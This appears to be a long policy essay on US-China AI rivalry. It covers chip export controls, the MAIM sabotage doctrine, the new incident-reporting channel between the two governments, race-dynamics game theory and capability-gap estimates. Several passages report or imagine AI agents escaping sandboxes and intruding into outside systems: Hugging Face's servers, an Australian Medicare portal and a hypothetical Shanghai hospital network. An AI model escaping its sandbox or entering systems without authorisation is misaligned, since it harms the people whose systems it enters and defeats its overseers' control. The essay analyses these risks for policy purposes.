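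The approvals were large enough to add substantially to China's supply of AI chips. Huawei, China's leading maker of these chips, shipped 572,000 in China in the first half of 2026. Assuming that every approved chip was an H200 and that a typical Huawei chip had half the computing power of an H200, the approved chips would have provided about three times as much computing power as Huawei's shipments in those six months.

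Congress now wants to limit the administration's discretion. It may add three bills to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA).

| Bill | Weakness it addresses | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Licences for advanced chips, and renting abroad | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and restrict remote access to advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Smuggling | Require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad |
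| MATCH Act | Chipmaking machines from allied countries | Have US officials negotiate with allies, then impose controls on foreign suppliers |

Both bills have changed during negotiations. As introduced, the AI OVERWATCH Act gave Congress 30 days to block certain licences. Lau and colleagues describe an updated version with a permanent ban, while Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, says the ban would last at least 18 months. An earlier version of the MATCH Act would have forbidden companies such as ASML to service restricted machines already in China, but they would now need American permission. These machines need regular maintenance, so a ban on servicing would have reduced the output of factories China has already built.

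The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the chip-tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia then weakened that objection by announcing that it would require some overseas cloud companies to run software that can report their chips' locations. A smuggler could still try to disable the software, so a lot depends on how hard the Commerce Department makes tampering.

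By 3 December 2026, the last of the congressional leaders had cleared all three bills, but none was yet law. The allegations about Megaspeed had helped the bills advance, as had a report that US intelligence officials considered one of its former executives, who was close to Huang, a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing rejects that claim. The White House had worked with lawmakers on the text without endorsing the bills, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Beijing had already attacked the bills in July as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). China can also retaliate, since it dominates the processing of rare earths, which many high-tech industries need.

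### Whether the controls have worked

China has much less computing power for AI than the United States. Epoch AI's survey of large AI clusters in early 2025 found about 75% of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China. The survey covered only a minority of the world's clusters and is now well out of date. It also can't show how much of the difference export controls caused, because American companies were spending far more on data centres anyway.

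The behaviour of Chinese companies is better evidence that the controls limit them. They sought hundreds of thousands of American chips even though Huawei was selling its own, and they rent chips abroad. They would have little reason to do either if they could buy enough computing power at home. This suggests a shortage but does not show how large it is. A shortage of chips also has not produced an equally large gap between models. Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times describes Chinese open-weight models as nearly as powerful as American ones and much cheaper to use.

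Opponents of the controls think they help Chinese chipmakers in the long run. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, compares them with a 1998 measure he voted for, which put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by designing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American restrictions. He sees the same thing happening with Huawei, whose half-year shipments rose to 572,000 chips, from just over 300,000 in the same half of 2025.

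Huawei has grown, and restrictions on Nvidia have surely helped it find customers. But China was already trying to replace foreign chips before 2022, so Huawei would probably have grown without the controls, if more slowly. Chip counts also don't measure how fast the chips are. The satellite comparison also fails for chipmaking machines, because European companies could build a satellite without American parts, but China is much further from replacing ASML. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine early that year, but that the machine had not yet produced working chips.

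Blocking chip sales to China without also blocking chipmaking machines gives Huawei a protected market and leaves China the tools to supply it. Blocking the machines too limits how much of that demand Huawei can meet. On this reasoning, the MATCH Act is the most valuable of the three bills for preserving the American lead, though it also depends most on cooperation from the Netherlands and Japan.

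### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A lead that grows too large creates another danger, because the country behind may try to stop the leader before it wins. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a strategy on this danger in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. The three argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop weapons that defeat even a nuclear deterrent. Its rivals would see an attempt to gain that control as a threat to their survival and try to disable the project before it succeeded. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from racing for dominance. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM.

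The sabotage would escalate in steps. A government would begin by spying on a rival's project, then covertly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre or its power supply with cyberweapons, and finally with missiles. The name MAIM echoes "mutual assured destruction", the Cold War standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, but MAIM relies on striking first, before the rival has finished its project.

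*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)* lists what a threat of this kind requires: a clear limit that rivals can monitor, the ability and will to act when someone crosses it, and a penalty large enough to change the other side's decision. Hendrycks and his colleagues would set the limit at fully autonomous AI research, the complete form of recursive self-improvement. Companies are likely to approach that limit gradually, so a foreign intelligence agency would have to work out whether people still did 10% of the research or none of it.

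Jason Ross Arnold doubts that spies could do this, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can see chips and data centres but not a better algorithm, which is why DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. Progress may also come too fast for spies to keep up, and may be spread across many laboratories. Spying can also turn into stealing. A government that sees a rival stockpiling chips might attack what turns out to be an ordinary cloud service, while one that misses a breakthrough might never get another chance to respond. These risks would tempt each side to strike early.

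Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most forecasts give autonomous research months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also think a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have said they might answer a severe enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where that limit lies. This is a fair point about a cyberattack that cuts off power, which everybody would notice, but a vague line is riskier when one side may not know it has crossed it.

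The threat of sabotage may also fail to deter. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND note that a state giving up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys. In an invented example, dominance is worth 100 to a government, sabotage would stop the project 80% of the time, and the data centres it would wreck are worth another 10. Carrying on has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 10 = 12, while stopping is worth nothing, so the government carries on. To deter it, sabotage would have to work more than 91% of the time or inflict damage of more than 25. This illustrates why a threat against data centres alone may be too weak, and why the threatening side would be tempted to aim at something more valuable.

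Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a determined rival. Protecting its data centres would be expensive and slow the rival down, and it might choose safer methods to avoid an attack. They believe that in practice a state would not carry on if it expected a strong response. They also think sabotage is feasible today, because the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily and most laboratories have poor security. A government might still hesitate to bomb a building in a nuclear-armed country during peacetime, and its rival would know that.

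Stability is the hardest test for MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja say the danger of war comes from the race to superintelligence itself, and that talks and agreed steps of escalation would reduce that danger. They also say MAIM does not require anyone to know who carried out an attack. Deterrence may work without that knowledge, but keeping the peace requires it. In July 2026, Hugging Face did not know for days whose agents had broken into its servers. If agents escaped from an American company and damaged a Chinese laboratory, Beijing might mistake the accident for the start of a sabotage campaign.

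MAIM also fits badly with the rest of the case for staying ahead. It works only if each country's projects remain open to attack, but a government that wants to keep its lead will protect its laboratories as well as it can. MAIM's supporters also expect rivals to sabotage any attempt at the "global dominance" that the White House says it wants. *Against racing to AGI (2025)* argues that even if the threats worked, they would slow progress rather than halt it for good. Hendrycks and Khoja largely agree, and hope the threats will delay progress by some years, until governments can verify an agreement.

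In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) prefer to make coming second less frightening by making the United States resilient enough to withstand a rival's breakthrough. A country that expects to survive one has less reason to attack or to race. The plan assumes that the breakthrough is survivable, which MAIM's proponents doubt.

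### What winning would mean

The administration uses "winning" in at least two senses. In the Action Plan, it means having the largest AI ecosystem, with as many countries as possible building on American chips and software. That is a reason to sell widely, and the former congressman in Townhall uses it to argue against the controls. When Bessent talks about China pulling away, winning means having a decisive advantage in what AI can do, which is a reason to sell China as little as possible. Washington was pursuing both goals with the H200, which helps explain the reversals over that chip.

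Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks what it would be leading in. America might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China has AI in more factories and vehicles. A lead matters militarily only if it lasts beyond the next model release and lets one side do something the other cannot counter, such as disabling its rival's weapons through a cyberattack. Supporters of the race can answer that recursive self-improvement might turn a small lead into such an advantage. If so, the last few months of the race matter a great deal, but developers would also have the least time to check their models during those months.

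Bauschard also thinks the argument assumes that AI will be powerful enough to overturn the balance of power yet still obey whoever builds it. The incidents of 2026 make that obedience hard to assume, since the agents that escaped belonged to the leading American companies. Amodei's version partly meets this objection because he wants to use the lead to work on safety, but it fails if that work takes longer than the lead lasts. The racing version has no good answer, because if nobody can control the most advanced models, the country in front reaches the danger first and exposes its allies as well as its rivals to the consequences.

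## The case for limited cooperation between rivals

Supporters of limited cooperation start with the dangers that a lead in AI does not protect either country from. An AI agent that escapes from an American laboratory can do as much damage in China as in the United States, and terrorists could use a stolen model against either country. Supporters accept that Washington and Beijing will not agree on common limits for AI development any time soon. But they argue that the two governments could still warn each other about accidents, compare ways of testing models and rule out a few uses that both fear. Officials who have worked together on small matters might later manage larger ones.

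Some people who want to win the race accept this too. In May 2026 Bessent said the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to Avcioglu's *US can hold AI talks with China* (2026). He thought Washington could hold such talks because it was "in the lead". Beijing also worries about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

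Warnings are the easiest of these measures, since a government that shares them risks little more than embarrassment. Sharing tests is riskier, because a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen contains dangerous material, and a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass. Governments could start by sharing less sensitive methods, such as how to tell when a model has recognised that it is being tested. The easiest prohibitions to agree on cover things that neither side wants to do. For example, neither government had shown any wish to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons when President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of that decision.

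### What the two governments agreed in September

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, without much success. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials.

The present dialogue began in September 2026 during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which quotes China's Commerce Ministry. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the session. Trade talks let the officials meet regularly, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could also interrupt the work on AI. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

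Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own list of results. The American wording below comes from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese government |
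|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The names differ because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which he thinks makes intelligence sound fake. His administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Researchers use the term more narrowly, and in their sense there may never have been an "SI incident" to report through the channel.

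*China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) described the result of the leaders' May summit as "a mutually useful ambiguity". Vague wording lets both leaders claim success, but it is much less useful to an official who must decide urgently whether to call the other government.

The channel has also been slow to take shape. Before the September summit, the American idea was an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, according to Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. A week after the summit, Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, still described it as something Washington was going to propose. On 10 November, Bessent said the two sides were setting it up. Each would promptly tell the other about serious incidents involving its own models,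 according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, which worked from the official text of his speech. The government required to report an incident would therefore be the one with the most reason to be embarrassed by it.

The Straits Times reported that the exchange Bessent expected on pre-release testing would also cover ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The exchange would not require either government to test anything or to act on a bad result.

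### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Back in Washington the next day, he promised "joint guardrails". This was a change, since he had said such rules would help China, but he did not say what they would require or when they would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

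Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither a military agreement nor guardrails, and on AI it includes only Xi's call for closer coordination on safety. Until Beijing confirms Bessent's version, it is safer to treat it as an American description of a conversation.

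The officials' dialogue was due to resume eight days after the summit. The Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November, and Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as upcoming on 24 November. By early December, neither government seems to have announced that the session took place or what it produced. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen may have counted as the promised exchange, as The Korea Times had expected in September. If so, the exchange produced a promise of guardrails that nobody has defined.

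The missing session mattered because the negotiators had left the difficult questions for it. A Chinese official involved in the talks said there had been too little time in September, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The two sides still had to decide what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They also had to agree which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what would happen to a government that failed to report one.

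### A call about a hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an agent overnight. The agent gets out of its sandbox and into the network of a hospital in Shanghai, where it searches for medical data. It doesn't damage any files, but it overloads the system doctors use to look at scans.

The hospital's staff notice the intrusion around 3 a.m. Under Chinese rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious network incident within an hour, and other operators within four. Officials in Beijing could know by about 7 a.m. that someone is inside the hospital's network, but they would not know who.

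The company may take longer to find out. In July, OpenAI took ten days to link the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. Once the company knows, California's law gives it up to 15 days to report, and may not require a report if the agent has injured nobody. Any report goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which can, but does not have to, pass it on to the federal government.

Federal officials then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough for a call. If the test is a threat to national security, a slow scan viewer in one hospital probably doesn't meet it. A better rule might require a call after any unauthorised entry by an AI agent into a hospital, power grid or similar system in the other country, whether or not it did harm.

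On the call, the American official explains that the intruder is a runaway test agent, lists the internet addresses it is using and says what the company has done to stop it. Chinese engineers can then block those addresses. But their superiors also have to decide whether to believe the explanation, since American spies could use the same one as cover. The agent's logs would help convince them, but the company and US security agencies might not want to hand those over.

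| Step | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The hospital or the company detects the agent | Possible, but companies have missed or misread the signs |
| The hospital reports to Chinese authorities | A duty with short deadlines |
| The company reports to American authorities | A state duty, with a narrow definition |
| The report reaches the officials who run the channel | No published procedure |
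| Officials compare the incident with a shared threshold | No published threshold |
| One government calls the other | Agreed in principle, with the channel still being set up in November |
| Both sides exchange evidence and contain the agent | No published rules |

A line of communication also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

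The government that should make the call also has reasons to stay silent. In an invented example, admitting the accident causes it 2 units of harm through embarrassment, while being mistaken for an attacker causes 50. If p is the probability that the victim will discover the agent and blame that government, the expected harm from silence is 50p, so calling is better whenever p is above 4%. In the hospital, p would be far higher because the doctors had already noticed something wrong. But Australia's systems never detected the agent in the Medicare portal. A channel that depends on self-interest would fail most often in cases like the Medicare one, where the victim most needs to hear from somebody else.

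Governments faced a similar problem after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. By September, governments had adopted a convention that obliges a country to notify others promptly if an accident on its territory could send radiation across a border. They agreed quickly because the Soviet attempt at secrecy had just failed publicly. The AI incidents of 2026 were embarrassing in much the same way, but they did far less harm, so governments have been under less pressure to write down the details.

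### What China wants

At the White House in September, Xi said that AI must stay "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), and he used nearly the same words in Shenzhen. He also said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. That second remark seems to refer to American chip controls, so Beijing's offer to cooperate on safety comes with a request for access to technology.

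China also doesn't want the two superpowers to settle everything between themselves. On 28 September a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI worldwide. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said the United Nations should be the main channel, though China would also keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This position is principled, and it is also convenient for China because every country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, where China can look for support among developing countries that Washington has no plan to include.

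In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the Global South, at its annual AI conference in Shanghai a year later. Countries that can't buy American models cheaply, or don't trust them, may care more about access to Chinese models than about a warning channel they aren't part of.

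Chinese commentators and state media are suspicious of American motives. Before the September summit, they argued that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing the race, according to Asia Times. They expected more American controls and thought these would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. To them, an American call for everyone to slow down can look like containment, because a follower that slows down stays behind. Amodei's plan gives some grounds for this reading, because it would combine slower American development with chip controls meant to hold China back too. American chip policy gives further grounds, since Washington tightened its rules again on 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen.

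Beijing's suspicion of Washington's motives for slowing down makes a shared limit on the pace of AI development hard to negotiate, but Beijing has still discussed sharing warnings. A warning from an American official can make a hospital in Shanghai safer whatever Washington's motives are.

### The wider forums

A channel between two governments does not help a third country when an AI agent breaks into its computers. Several forums that include more countries could provide part of that help.

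| Forum | Members | What they have to do | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Talk and, once the channel works, send warnings | Every other country |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts serving as individuals | Report on the evidence, without prescribing policy | Governments, by design |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN member states | Discuss | Nobody, formally |
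| Paris call for AI safety and security, November 2026 | Its signatories | Give political support, with no legal duties | The United States and China |

The two UN bodies work together. The panel published its first report in time for the first session of the Global Dialogue, in Geneva in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). A shared account of the evidence could help rivals who otherwise suspect each other's scientists of exaggerating or hiding risks. But the panel can't inspect laboratories, and its mandate excludes military AI. The United States also voted against the list of experts in February 2026, so it may feel free to ignore their reports.

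The Paris call has a more obvious weakness, because the United States and China, which build nearly all frontier models, have not signed it. China's absence is more surprising, since it signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, when the United States and Britain refused to. Absent powers sometimes join later. The United States joined France's similar 2018 Paris call on cybersecurity three years after its launch, although China never did.

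### How the Montreal Protocol grew

Supporters of limited cooperation can point to the ozone treaties, which began modestly and became strict. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to little more than studying the ozone layer together and sharing information about it. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, industrial countries promised to halve their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the members decided to eliminate those gases by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries moved their deadline up to 1996.

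The treaty's design made this easier. A large enough majority could speed up the cuts in a listed gas, and the decision bound every member without a new round of ratification. Scientists reviewed the evidence at least every four years, so members regularly had occasion to reconsider the cuts. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. Developing countries got ten extra years to make the cuts and, from 1990, a fund to cover their additional costs. China joined in 1991.

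An AI agreement could borrow some features of the ozone treaties. Washington and Beijing might begin with a narrow list of incidents to report and let their officials lengthen it at each meeting. Writing in Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the dialogue next take up what developers must do before they release a system. The two governments would then move from exchanging information to accepting duties, as governments did when they followed the Vienna Convention with the Montreal Protocol.

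But CFCs were an easier problem than AI. Chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes, and giving up CFCs did not weaken any country's military. A CFC is also a fixed molecule, whereas a dangerous AI capability has to be redefined as models change. Air sampling can reveal banned CFC emissions, but it can't detect a secret training run. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

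The biggest difference between phasing out CFCs and governing AI may be time. Governments took 11 years to go from pledging research to ending CFC production in industrial countries, with a few exemptions. If AI companies produce a stronger model every 120 days, they will produce about 33 in 11 years.

### Whether talks replace action

A dialogue lets governments appear to act without imposing any rules. Before the September summit, Trump said AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", and he claimed that China agreed. After two summits, the dialogue has not created a new duty for any developer in either country. Beijing might also ask for concessions in return for continuing to talk. According to Brookings, the two sides have yet to settle how the dialogue relates to chip export controls, and a president who wants a successful summit could be tempted to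 loosen those controls.

There is little sign of that so far. Washington tightened its chip rules days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the leaders met anyway. Trump also opposed binding rules for American companies long before the dialogue began, so it is hard to blame the talks for the lack of them. If anything, "joint guardrails" are a small step towards such rules. The talks also don't prevent anyone else from acting. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator quoted by 玉渊谭天, thinks his state could build trust with China first because the federal government is slow. California can't make treaties, but it has signed non-binding climate agreements with Chinese authorities, and its emergency office already receives the incident reports that a warning channel would need.

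This defence gets weaker each time a meeting's only result is an agreement to meet again. The leaders expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December. By then their officials could publish a threshold, name the people who would make and take the calls, and rehearse with an invented accident. A rehearsal would cost almost nothing and reveal nothing about either side's best models, so a government would have trouble justifying a refusal.

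## Does slowing down hand the lead to a rival?

A government can share warnings with a rival without slowing its own developers. Slowing them down is riskier, because a rival that carries on might catch up. Bessent assumes that China would carry on. Whether he is right depends partly on what each government believes about the danger. How much the United States would lose by slowing down depends on the size of its lead and on how much of China's progress comes from following American companies.

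### Beliefs that make racing pay

Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race or slow down. In this invented example, a country that gets ahead gains 10 and the one left behind gains nothing. If they stay level, each gains 6. But if either races, there is a chance p of a disaster that leaves both at −10. When p is 10%, the expected results are as follows, with the American result first.

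| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 6, 6 | −1, 8 |
| **US races** | 8, −1 | 4.4, 4.4 |

If China slows, the United States gets a payoff of 8 by racing and 6 by slowing. If China races, the United States gets 4.4 by racing and −1 by slowing. Racing is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice, so both race and get 4.4 when they could have had 6 by slowing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise to slow down means little unless someone can enforce it.

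Now suppose both governments think the chance of disaster is 30%.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US slows** | 6, 6 | −3, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, −3 | 1.2, 1.2 |

The United States now does better by slowing if China slows, but still does better by racing if China races. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a deer only together but can each catch a hare alone. Slowing is the better choice for the United States if it is at least 68% confident that China will slow too. If the chance of disaster were 50%, about 33% confidence would be enough.

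With these numbers, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when p passes 20%, but only if both governments believe the risk is that high. If Washington thinks the danger is 30% and Beijing thinks it is 10%, Beijing will race, and Washington will race because it expects Beijing to. Slowing down alone makes sense only if a country believes the risk is higher. If each racing country adds its own independent chance of disaster, then once that chance passes 37.5%, a country does better to slow down whatever its rival does. Someone who thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome, as Scholz does, can therefore favour stopping first.

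The value of winning matters as much as the danger. If getting ahead were worth 20 instead of 10, p would have to pass 47% before mutual restraint was better than racing alone. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) contrasts Amodei's caution with Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", which implies a very large prize. China may see a smaller one. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world than about reaching human-level AI first. But he attributed this partly to China's shortage of chips and capital, so its priorities might change if it had more of both.

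In February 2025 Amodei thought the arguments about danger were strong enough to worry him but too weak to make two competing superpowers stop, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*. The incidents of 2026 have added evidence, but a government that sees its rival's warnings as a trick won't revise its estimate of the danger because of them. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described his plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development", according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

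### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race between n teams. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

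A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own. Suppose nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. By cutting its safety by a small amount ε, a team raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

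s = µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

More teams or more enmity therefore reduce safety. A higher µ increases safety, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains little. With µ = 2 and full enmity (e = 1), the formulas for three levels of knowledge give these chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
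| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take risks. Lower enmity (e) makes disaster much less likely. If e falls to 0.5, five teams that know nothing about capabilities face a 20% chance of disaster instead of 60%.

One exception is that extra teams make the race safer when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. At µ = 10 and full enmity, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%.

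When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity (e), up to a maximum of 1. A follower that wants to win must be less careful than the leader by the full size of the lead, and beyond a certain point the extra risk isn't worth it. This is close to Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, but his rule leaves out enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader's safety level is only 0.3. Halving enmity raises it to 0.6 with the same lead. Better relations can therefore increase safety just as a longer lead can. A very long lead might worsen relations, since China could think its chance to act was running out and act while it still could, as Bauschard warns.

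Later work qualifies the 2013 model's result about information. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager point out that countries which learn about each other's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, but may cut corners if they find they are close. In their model, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge except in highly decisive races, where a small edge almost guarantees victory. The 2013 model assumes the most decisive kind of race, in which the highest score always wins.

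The length of the race also matters. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues found that developers who ignore safety win when the race is short. In a long race, society does better under some conditions if developers take more risks, so a rule that suits one kind of race could do harm in the other. Nobody knows whether the current AI race is short or long, though Amodei's fear of recursive self-improvement suggests it is short.

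These results give companies a reason to be careful about what they publish. Rivals can use OpenAI's perplexity scores to judge how close they are, which might make a decisive race worse. Reports on a company's safety practices carry less of that risk and could reassure a rival that nobody is skipping precautions. Armstrong and his co-authors also admit that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

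### How far ahead the United States is

Most estimates of the lead are backward-looking. If a Chinese model released in June matches an American one released in February, the gap is four months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 contrasts this with the forward-looking gap, the time a follower will need to reach today's best model. A government considering a slowdown needs the forward-looking figure, but that is a forecast, so most people report the backward-looking one.

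Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, including mathematics and software engineering. Britain's AI Security Institute measured only hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Amodei's figure, which Freedom Bunker takes from his November essay, is his own judgement.

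| Estimate | What it compares | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models, overall | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best closed and open-weight models, overall | From January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, five fields | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro against the closed frontier, hacking only | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
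| Amodei | American and Chinese frontier models | November 2026 | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

The four-month figure compares open models with closed ones, and some Chinese models are closed, so it doesn't directly measure how far China is behind. Epoch AI also puts the same gap at 8 index points and finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year. At that rate, an open model would need almost seven months to reach today's best closed model. The backward-looking gap of four months is shorter, probably because the frontier moves in jumps.

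The choice of tests matters even more. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI added tests missing from DeepSeek's report, some of them private, and found a gap of eight months. On a private programming test, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 78%. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants to be ahead, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

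CAISI's method borrows from school exams. It gives each model a capability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model answers correctly with probability

1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

It then finds the values that best fit all the results. This puts a new model on the same scale as older ones and shows which of them the new model matches.

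AISI found that open models had narrowed their gap in hacking, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched models four months older. In a simulated attack on a company network, it only matched a model almost seven months older, but AISI treats that result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. The models it matched came out before Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large jumps in April. Nobody yet knows how quickly open models will repeat those jumps.

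Kimi K3, released in July by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, beat leading American models at building the visible part of websites but trailed the strongest ones in tests of hacking ability. After the website result, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead. But in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It never gained full control of a target in 41 attempts, while those models did so 20 times on average. The two institutes did not estimate the gap in months.

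A percentage can also mislead. The Next Web (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, reported that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "collapsed to 2.7%". The figure comes from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The American model scored 1,503 and the Chinese one 1,464. The percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary, but a 39-point difference means that people would prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons.

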